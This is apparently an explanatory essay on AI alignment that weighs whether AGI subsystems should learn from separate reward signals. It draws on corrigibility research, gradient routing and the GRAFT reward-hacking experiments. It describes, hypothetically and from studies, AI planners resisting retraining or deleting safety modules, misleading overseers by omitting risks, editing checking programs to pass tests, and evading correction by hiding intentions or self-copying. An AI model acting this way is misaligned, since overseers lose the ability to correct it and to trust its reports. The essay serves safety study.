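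His second reply was that he would not rely on a promising set of rewards alone. He said developers should first find a plan that might work, look for ways it could fail, and revise it until they can reason about it more rigorously. They should then add other protections, such as testing, tools for inspecting the AGI's thoughts, and limits on its access to the outside world.

The first reply is a good reason to study internal conflict, but not to create more of it. Human feedback may oppose what an AGI currently wants, but adding a second module that can plan against the first creates a new problem. Separate signals therefore need a benefit that outweighs this risk, such as keeping perception accurate. The second reply is mostly a concession to the objection, since it does not depend on designers getting the balance right.

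### Would a divided agent redesign itself?

An agent is reflectively stable if it would not change its own design even if it could. A divided agent might seem unlikely to be reflectively stable, because the part in control could benefit from making every other part share its goal.

Byrnes answers with the example of a system made up of himself and AlphaZero, a chess-playing program. He cares about things like world peace, while AlphaZero only tries to win at chess, but he would enjoy having the program and wouldn't want to change its goal. Similarly, if he could edit his brain, he would not train his low-level senses on the reward that trains his decisions, because he wants to see the world accurately.

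He makes an exception for powerful agents. If AlphaZero could pursue its goal by any means and with unlimited ability, he would want it to share his goals. But the actual program is no more of a threat to him than a pocket calculator. He therefore argues that parts with different goals can form a stable whole as long as the other parts are not powerful goal-seekers.

But limiting the power of those parts is not enough. Byrnes's brainstem is not a powerful goal-seeker, yet he complains about it and says he might make a few changes to his brain if he could. The robot's brake module is not powerful either, but if the planner could edit the robot's design, it could raise its return from 0.53 on the long route to 0.81 on the bridge by deleting that module.

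The same planner might refuse to change the vision system. Suppose it values parcels actually reaching their destination, and someone offers to train the vision system on the delivery reward. The vision system might then register deliveries that never happened. The planner would predict fewer real deliveries and reject the offer, as Byrnes would.

A divided agent's stability depends heavily on whether the part that can change the agent's design benefits from the other parts. A planner that valued its overseers' ability to stop it would also have a reason to keep the brake module.

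A single planner with several goals can also be stable. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI that cares 60% about paperclips and 40% about staples. It might make only paperclips for now, but it has no reason to delete its interest in staples, since these could become easier to make later. If instead one planner cared only about paperclips and another only about staples, each could get more of what it wanted by disabling the other, unless fighting would leave it with less than sharing would.

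### Three phases of training

Even if the finished agent would be stable, it might be dangerous during training. Byrnes hopes that an AGI will end up corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers. He divides its training into three phases:

- On the Path of Incompetence, the planner isn't capable enough to make and carry out a plan to undermine the other modules.
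- In the Fraught Valley, the planner is capable enough to undermine them but not yet corrigible.
- On the Trail of Corrigibility, the planner understands how its designers built it and approves, even though some of its parts do not share its goals.

The Fraught Valley is dangerous because a planner with a partly learned goal may resist learning the rest. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that an AI can usually achieve its current goal better if it keeps that goal. Suppose the robot's planner has learned to value deliveries but not yet safety. It predicts 100 deliveries if it stays as it is and 60 if its designers retrain it to be more careful. Blocking the retraining is therefore worth up to 40 deliveries under its current goal.

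The paper proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible one without reducing performance. The method uses the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without sacrificing anything. If this worked for the planner, its designers could remove its incentive to block retraining before it became able to do so.

Byrnes wants to shorten the Fraught Valley as much as possible, and ideally eliminate it. One approach is to make the oversight tools harder to corrupt, so that the planner takes longer to become able to defeat them. He doubts that any tool could withstand a superintelligent opponent, but thinks every obstacle helps. The other approach is to give the planner good motivations earlier. If the planner became able to defeat the tools after 40 days of training and became corrigible after 60, the valley would last 20 days. Making the tools hold out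 10 days longer and the planner corrigible 10 days sooner would eliminate it.

The second approach is difficult for an AGI that learns its world model from scratch. Designers cannot give such a system the goal of helping people before it has a concept of people. But by the time it understands people, it may also understand that they are overseeing it and that it could interfere. Byrnes suggests teaching it the concepts needed for corrigibility early and delaying self-awareness, or building some of these concepts in directly. He calls the problem "a terrifying awful mess", but doesn't think it is necessarily impossible to solve.

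Adding modules with their own rewards could make the Fraught Valley start earlier, because the valley begins when the planner can defeat the weakest module that matters for safety.

### Subgoals that serve the main goal

Demski and Garrabrant argue that designers should aim for a unified system that doesn't work against itself. They begin with an agent split into an epistemic and an instrumental system, as in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. If the instrumental system becomes much more capable, it may try to fool the epistemic system. They admit that treating the two systems as separate agents isn't very realistic, but they expect similar problems in systems whose parts nobody designed deliberately.

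They also recognise that an agent may need parts with different goals. An agent that builds houses might have one part that designs the stairs. This part should care about stairs, but only as part of a house, or it may fill the house with them. Giving it the goal of building a good house would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. But a simpler goal could reward it for convincing the rest of the system that the stairs are good, rather than for building good stairs.

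Another risk arises when designers cannot solve a problem themselves and have a program search for a solution. The search may find a system that pursues its own goals, like the mesa-optimisers described in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Demski and Garrabrant think subsystems that people design completely might not be very hard to align, and they worry more about subsystems found by search.

Modules with separate reward signals fall between these two cases. A designer can write every module's reward explicitly, but a module can still learn a goal that doesn't match its reward.

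One way to reduce the danger is to search for good stairs without creating a system that has goals about stairs. This resembles Byrnes's argument that AlphaZero is safe partly because it only chooses chess moves. But Demski and Garrabrant worry that powerful search tends to produce systems with goals anyway. They object to parts with conflicting goals, which doesn't rule out training parts differently. A unified agent could include a vision module that learns by prediction, but it could not include both the robot's planner and its brake module unless the planner's goals also favored having the brake.

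### The non-adversarial principle

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a stricter rule in 2017. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, designers should build an AGI that never comes into conflict with its human operators. If the AGI has an off-switch, designers should first ask how to make it want the switch to exist, and only then how to protect the switch.

Yudkowsky argues that designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to harm or outwit them. Even if an AGI looks for a way onto the internet and finds none, its designers are relying on having blocked every route, including ones they never imagined. They may still disconnect it from the internet as a fallback, just as nuclear power stations have containment buildings in case of a meltdown but are still designed to avoid one.

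Arbital applies the principle to an AGI and its operators and does not discuss separate reward signals, but the same reasoning applies inside an agent. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* includes the principle in its reading list on subsystem alignment. Arbital compares an AI designed to work against its operators to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. The robot with the brake module is a similar design, because its planner searches for ways around a part its designers added for safety. On this view, a brake is acceptable as a fallback, but the designers should first build a planner that would not try to defeat it.

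In the less obvious case of the songbird, the part that allocates the bird's time gains from bad singing, so it might spoil the song by scheduling practice when the bird is tired. A simple bird may never discover this strategy, but a capable planner could. The two-signal design therefore satisfies the non-adversarial principle only if the part that allocates time cannot work out how to spoil the song, or has some other reason not to.

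A single reward signal would not automatically satisfy the principle. An AI searching for ways to fetch coffee may discover that it can't fetch coffee after someone shuts it down, and look for ways to prevent the shutdown. Arbital describes how simple fixes fail. If designers make the AI want a shutdown button to exist, it may still want nobody to press it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people decide to press it, it may try to influence that decision. Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

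Marklund and colleagues describe another possible problem, in which designers want an AI to shut down, but its reward function also gives it some reward for steps towards shutdown. The AI might keep taking those steps without ever shutting down, because shutting down would end the reward.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms (2024) offers a different way to avoid conflict between an AI's goals. In *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), Harms argues that developers should train an AI to have corrigibility as its only top-level goal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe this goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the AI.

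Harms worries that any top-level goal besides corrigibility could give an AI a reason to resist correction. Suppose developers train an AI to value ethics and corrigibility equally, but it learns a slightly wrong version of ethics. It may then deceive its developers to stop them from changing its ethics, believing that this is the ethical choice. An AI whose only top-level goal is corrigibility can still do useful things, such as fetching coffee, because the people in charge ask for them. If they tell it to stop, it has no separate goal of fetching coffee that could make it refuse.

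Harms also expects an AI that is nearly corrigible to help its developers make it more corrigible, since it would want them to correct its flaws. Most other goals lack this advantage. For example, an AI that is nearly right about ethics would usually try to protect its current ethical views.

Like Arbital, Harms does not specify how many reward signals an agent should have. He calls CAST a target, not a technique, so it is compatible with different architectures and training methods. A perception module could learn by prediction and a motor module could have its own reward, as long as neither acquired a goal that competes with corrigibility. A planner whose only goal is to make deliveries does not fit CAST, even if another module has learned a safety goal. Byrnes also wants the planner to become corrigible, but he expects its motivation to be somewhat wrong and looks for designs that could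 work anyway.

Harms mentions a serious difficulty with his proposal. As an AI becomes more capable, it may learn general habits of protecting itself and its goals, which could make it less corrigible. He doesn't know whether this effect would be stronger than a nearly corrigible AI's tendency to accept further correction.

He has since become less confident in parts of the proposal. A note added to *0. CAST* says that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically "failed catastrophically". He also found flaws in his picture of corrigibility as a basin that nearly corrigible AIs would roll into. Wilbin, who interviewed him in October 2025, reports that essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice and that there were no benchmarks or training runs.

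## Would separate reward signals make AI systems safer?

The third case in *Reward Is Not Enough* is about honesty. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is trying to invent a better solar panel and also tells its designers about the work. One part of its network searches for panel designs, and another chooses the words it says to the designers. Byrnes argues that the two parts should learn from different rewards.

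He accepts that one reward signal would be enough if designers could shape an AGI's motivation precisely. The AGI would then want a better panel only as a way of helping people, and its desire to help would also make it speak helpfully. But he expects the motivation to be slightly wrong at best, and certainly wrong early in training, when the AGI is still learning that people exist. An AGI that wants the panel too much may choose words that manipulate its designers into letting the project continue.

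### A separate reward for speaking

Suppose the AGI has found an efficient panel that might release toxic dust. The designers have a 20% chance of letting it finish the panel if its report mentions the dust, and a 90% chance if the report leaves it out. A finished panel brings a reward of 1, so the expected reward is 0.2 for the honest report and 0.9 for the misleading one. A speaking part that learns from the panel reward will learn to leave out the dust.

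The designers could add a bonus b for honest reports and send the total reward to both parts. The honest report is then worth 0.2 + b, which is more than 0.9 if b is more than 0.7. But if the panel brings a reward of 10, b has to be more than 7. If the speaking part receives only the honesty reward, the designers don't have to match the bonus to the panel's reward. The speaking part gains nothing from the panel, so it reports the dust however much the panel is worth.

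Byrnes says he has no specific plan for building such a system, but he would be surprised if the safest possible design used exactly the same reward for making plans and for talking to people. He compares using separate rewards to having a robot act while a separate tool inspects it. The tool does not need to share the robot's goals.

However, the planner still influences what the speaking part knows. If the planner learns only from the panel reward, telling the speaking part about the risk of dust is worth 0.2 to it and concealing the risk is worth 0.9, so it could learn to conceal the risk, much as the delivery robot's planner learned to tilt the camera. The speaking part would then honestly repeat an incomplete account. A shared bonus has an advantage here, because if the planner also received a large enough bonus for complete reports, it would gain by disclosing the risk.

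The designers could instead connect the speaking part directly to the calculations the planner uses to compare panels. The planner could then hide a fact only by not using it, which might make its designs worse. But this only deters it from hiding facts it needs, and a planner rewarded for efficiency alone doesn't need information about dust.

### Rewarding honesty or the appearance of honesty

The honesty reward also has to measure honesty. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying looks the same to the learner as a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose the designers give an accurate but complicated report a score of 0.7. They give a simple, false report 0.9 if they miss the error and 0 if they notice it. If they notice 10% of such errors, false reports average 0.81, and the speaking part learns to write them. The designers would have to notice more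 than 22% of the errors for accurate reports to score higher on average.

A separate reward therefore removes the speaking part's motive to promote the panel. This is an improvement, because the speaking part's errors no longer favour the panel in particular. But it can still have a motive to please its graders, and if they like good news, it may not tell them about the dust.

Byrnes expects that any reward based only on outward behaviour will miss some well-hidden misconduct, and so will teach an AI that breaking rules is fine when nobody notices. He thinks human social drives work differently because they respond partly to what a person is thinking.

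He illustrates this with another spider. The genome can build a circuit that detects a spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider out of sight. If only the sight of a spider brings a negative reward, a person can get relief by closing their eyes, which was Ned's problem. But the brain might also contain a predictor that learns which thoughts accompany the sight of a spider. If this predictor can also trigger a negative reward, knowing a spider is nearby stays unpleasant even with closed eyes.

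By the same reasoning, a predictor that learned from the lies designers had noticed might also respond to lies they had missed. This would work only if the two kinds of lie had something in common inside the AI.

### How developers reward language models

Current language models do not have separate parts for planning and speaking. After a model learns to predict text through self-supervised learning, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes reinforcement learning based on human judgement, in which an expert rates an answer or picks the best of several. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer or run tests.

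One response may receive grades for correctness, clarity, safety and length, which developers commonly merge into one number. In a popular algorithm called GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each response, which determines how strongly to reinforce it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

This can erase differences between the grades. In the table, the model writes two responses to each of two prompts, and each response can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being clear.

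| Prompt | Response | Correct | Clear | Total | Advantage from the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The second response to prompt 2 is better than the first in both respects, but GRPO reinforces it no more than the response to prompt 1 that is only correct. A 2026 method called GDPO calculates the advantages for each grade separately and then adds them, as in the last column. This preserves more of the information in the grades, but each response still gets one number, which is used to train the whole model.

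Giving different sentences different rewards would not separate the training either, because a model's plans and reports come from the same weights, as do the two roles in *Absolute Zero*. Some researchers also advise developers not to base rewards on a model's written reasoning, since the model could learn to hide its intentions there.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that text prediction gives today's language models some protection. A model that sees the letter "a" come next in a text learns to write "a" in that context, so it copies human behaviour without needing a reason to. A reinforcement learning agent that watches people learns what they do, but copies them only if it wants to. Byrnes therefore takes a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence that it is kind.

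He wrote this in April 2025, when he thought language models' abilities came overwhelmingly from text prediction, and he expected more reinforcement learning to weaken the protection. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' reports showing that recent leading models engage in reward hacking, earning reward in ways the developers did not intend.

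### Confining what a reward can change

Gradient routing trains different parts of one network on different data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a change to backpropagation. For each piece of training data, the designer chooses a mask, a set of multipliers for the learning signals that travel back through the network. A multiplier of 1 lets a signal through and 0 blocks it. The whole network still produces the answer, but only the chosen parts learn from the result.

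In Byrnes's example, the designers could block the honesty reward from the planner's weights and the panel reward from the speaking part's weights. Cloud and colleagues tested a related problem, though not this setup, in a grid of 25 squares. An agent could end an episode by reaching a diamond or a ghost, and they wanted it to choose the diamond. In most episodes, the training process had no information about which one the agent had reached, but the agent could see in advance which squares were under observation.

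The network had two expert modules and a gate that set how much each influenced the agent's moves. In observed episodes where the agent reached a diamond, only the diamond expert learned, and the gate learned to rely on it. The ghost expert learned from ghosts in the same way. In unobserved episodes, the whole network learned. After training, the researchers steered the agent with the diamond expert alone.

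This worked well enough to be useful when only 1% of squares were observed. At 5%, it performed about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much observation. One alternative gave a reward of −1 for reaching an observed ghost and 1 for any other ending. Agents trained this way learned to avoid observed ghosts and go to nearby unobserved ones.

Cloud and colleagues note that no reward function could specify the right behaviour here, because it could not distinguish a diamond from an unobserved ghost. The cause is missing information, not the use of a single number, so two rewards that lacked the same information would have the same problem.

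Gradient routing can work with few labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a region of the network has learned something useful from labelled data, it also helps with similar unlabelled data, so other regions have less need to learn it. The researchers confined learning about the word "California" to one number in several layers of a language model. That number also came to represent related words that they had not labelled, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

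Deleting a region of a model can also remove abilities the designer wants to keep. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters, confining what it learned about 20 virology-related words to one region, then deleted that region. The model became much worse at predicting both virology texts and ordinary educational texts. After a little retraining, including on two virology texts, its prediction error remained 0.182 above the original level on virology texts but only 0.032 above it on educational texts. They found that the results depended heavily on which data and region they chose, and they describe their reinforcement learning test as simplistic and narrow.

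### Removing learned cheating

Ward and colleagues apply gradient routing to reward hacking in larger language models. Their method, called GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter, to a model whose original weights stay fixed. A monitor checks each response for cheating. When it flags one, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength. Both adapters learn from the unflagged responses. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

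The monitor determines which part of the model learns from a response's reward, without changing the reward itself. Both adapters have the same reward function, but when the monitor flags a response, the reward for that response trains only one of them.

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that reached a target, and return it with a program for checking the answer. The model received full reward if its solution passed the program it returned, so it could cheat by changing that program. The monitor detected only one type of cheating, returning a program that any answer would pass. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged responses, the model stopped using this trick, but in about 26% of its responses it removed a rule from the checking program, which the monitor did not detect.

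During GRAFT training, the complete model used the recognisable trick in up to 38% of its responses. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of every type fell almost to zero. On a version of the task that allowed no cheating, the model's success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both adapters learned from every response, the model still cheated in about 22% of its responses after the deletion, so much of the drop in cheating came from the routing.

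Ward and colleagues also used supervised learning, with no rewards, to train Qwen3-32B to imitate solutions to programming tasks. Half of the examples involved cheating, but only a fifth of these were labelled. When instructed to look for ways to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never cheated, while the original model and one trained only on honest examples each cheated on about 30% of them. Without the instruction, most methods produced little cheating and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained only one model with each method, and they acknowledge that ignoring an instruction may not be desirable.

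It isn't clear why GRAFT also prevents cheating that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible mechanisms:

- A model that already earns reward from a recognisable trick has less reason to discover others.
- If the forget adapter makes all cheating more likely, an unflagged case comes as less of a surprise and changes the retain adapter less.
- Absorption may direct what the model learns from unflagged cheating into the forget adapter.

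The first mechanism cannot explain the supervised experiment, because the examples there were fixed. The researchers also call their evidence for absorption weak. GRAFT can also fail if a model cheats in every response, because it then never practises the real task. The forget adapter may also learn useful skills, which are lost when it is removed.

Byrnes's AGI presents a harder problem because developers need the planner's panel designs, so they cannot delete the planner as they could an adapter that has learned to cheat. Routing would keep the panel reward from training the speaking part directly, but the speaking part would still depend on information from the planner and would learn to respond to whatever the planner sent.

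### Separate objectives that people can inspect

Vamplew and colleagues would separate an agent's reward by objective rather than by subsystem. In their reply to *Reward is enough*, they compare the pebble-collecting agent with the one in a well-known thought experiment, where a superintelligent AI enslaves humanity and uses all available resources to make paperclips. Both agents have a single simple objective and no reason to stop. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, proposes giving an agent a reward with several entries, one for its main task and others for matters such as safety, law and ethics. The agent learns to predict each entry and combines the predictions with a rule that people can change.

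Suppose the solar panel AGI has found three designs. It scores each design by multiplying the chance of toxic dust by a weight and subtracting the result from the panel's efficiency, with the chance and the efficiency both in percentage points.

| Design | Efficiency | Chance of dust | Score, weight 0.2 | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 5% | 23.0 | 19.0 | −26.0 |
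| B | 22% | 0.5% | 21.9 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| C | 20% | 0.1% | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.0 |

With a weight of 0.2, the AGI picks design A. A reviewer who saw only the score of 23.0 would not know how much risk it included. Separate entries show the reviewer that A gains two points of efficiency over B at ten times the risk. The reviewer can then raise the weight to 1, and the AGI will switch to B without learning anything new. The rule for combining the entries doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

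Vamplew and colleagues describe a regular cycle of review and adjustment. If an agent makes the wrong trade-off, the overseers change how it selects its behaviour. If its predictions are wrong, it needs more training. If the designers left out an objective, they have to change the system itself. For example, a parrot might get loose in an automated factory whose AI has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The AI could ask a person what to do or shut down safely. But if the parrot flew straight into the production line, the AI would have to act immediately and report its decision for later review.

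The main technical drawback is that learning about several objectives usually takes more computation. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the agent may need less experience overall if its objectives change. They also report that, in their work on avoiding side effects, finding a safe policy was sometimes much harder with a single reward.

A commenter on the forum post asked whether the proposal offers anything beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. The question is fair, because splitting the reward does not make any of the measurements correct. If the safety score is based on the risk described in the AGI's reports, the AGI can improve its score by writing less candid reports. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI might deceive its overseers or be too complicated for them to understand, but they think having several objectives would still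 make it more transparent than having one.

### Seeing why a plan appeals

Byrnes has suggested a related idea, in which an agent predicts each kind of reward separately so that people can see why a plan appeals to it. Suppose the solar panel AGI receives a bonus of 0.6 for an honest report. It predicts a panel reward of 0.9 and an honesty reward of 0 if it leaves out the dust, and a panel reward of 0.2 and an honesty reward of 0.6 if it reports the dust. The totals, 0.9 and 0.8, would show only that the AGI prefers the misleading report. The separate predictions would also show that this report appeals to it only because of the panel reward.

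An agent built this way could choose panels by the total but choose its words by the honesty prediction alone. It would then report the dust, as Byrnes wants the speaking part to do. But if the agent expected to fool its graders, it would also predict a high honesty reward for a well-crafted lie.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes also describes an agent that scores each plan on how well it fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It picks a plan that scores well on both. The second concept covers everything that happens during the plan, not just the final result, because otherwise the agent could take control from people and return it later. This proposal relies on the agent's concept of human control, so the designers would have to make sure the concept was accurate.

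### Rewards that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton expect future AI systems to learn mostly from their own experience over months or years. They want rewards to be based on the measured consequences of an agent's actions instead of an expert's prior opinion of those actions. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a scientific agent from measurements of carbon dioxide.

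Silver and Sutton propose combining measurements into a reward that changes with the user's wishes. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user then reported feeling exhausted, the system could give more weight to sleep and less to steps. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises the current reward, and at the upper level the system adjusts that reward to improve the user's feedback.

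They argue that this would make errors easier to correct. An AI that made too many paperclips could receive a different reward when people became concerned, before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, but say it does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted independently for long periods.

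Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit any of these rewards. It could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward included human feedback, it could force people to give positive feedback. He says the two-level proposal is vague and that he may have misunderstood it. On his reading, the system chooses weights for perhaps 100 measurements. He calls the options "a 100-dimensional snake pit" because every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, so a better way of choosing among them does not help.

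When an agent misbehaves, engineers already switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Silver and Sutton's proposal resembles this practice. Byrnes agrees that the approach works today, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself to another computer.

Byrnes claims that every combination is dangerous, but he supports this with examples rather than a proof. The examples mostly involve an agent that pursues its measured reward very closely, and researchers disagree about how often training produces such agents. But an agent with a different long-term goal could also have a reason to resist correction. Silver and Sutton's argument therefore depends on people noticing the problem and changing the reward while the agent still lets them.

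Separate reward signals would not make the measurements harder to fake. A step tracker attached to a paint shaker records false steps whether the resulting reward trains one part of the agent or all of it. But if the part that communicates with the user had its own honesty reward, it would have no incentive to hide the false steps, and it might report them if it had that information.

### Designing reward functions

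Byrnes wants reward function design to become a research field. He asks researchers to look for reward functions that would produce capable agents who do not ruthlessly seek power, though he allows that none may exist. He sees human compassion as evidence that such functions are possible, but says nobody yet understands how the human brain's reward function produces it.

One problem he describes is how closely an agent's goals should match its reward. Continued training brings the goals closer to the reward, including any mistakes in it. Stopping early might prevent the agent from learning to exploit those mistakes, but its goals would then depend more on its early experiences and might not extend sensibly to new situations.

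People sometimes limit this kind of learning. Someone may refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become a person who craves it, even though it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their own reward function. Byrnes points out that such choices look sensible to the people making them but would worry a designer whose AI did the same thing.

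He thinks stopping all learning about goals at a fixed time would be too crude, and suggests blocking only certain kinds of update in certain situations. In the solar panel example, the designers might stop adjusting the speaking part once it communicated honestly, but let the planner keep learning. The speaking part could then no longer learn to exploit mistakes in the honesty reward, but it also could not learn to explain dangers the planner discovered later.
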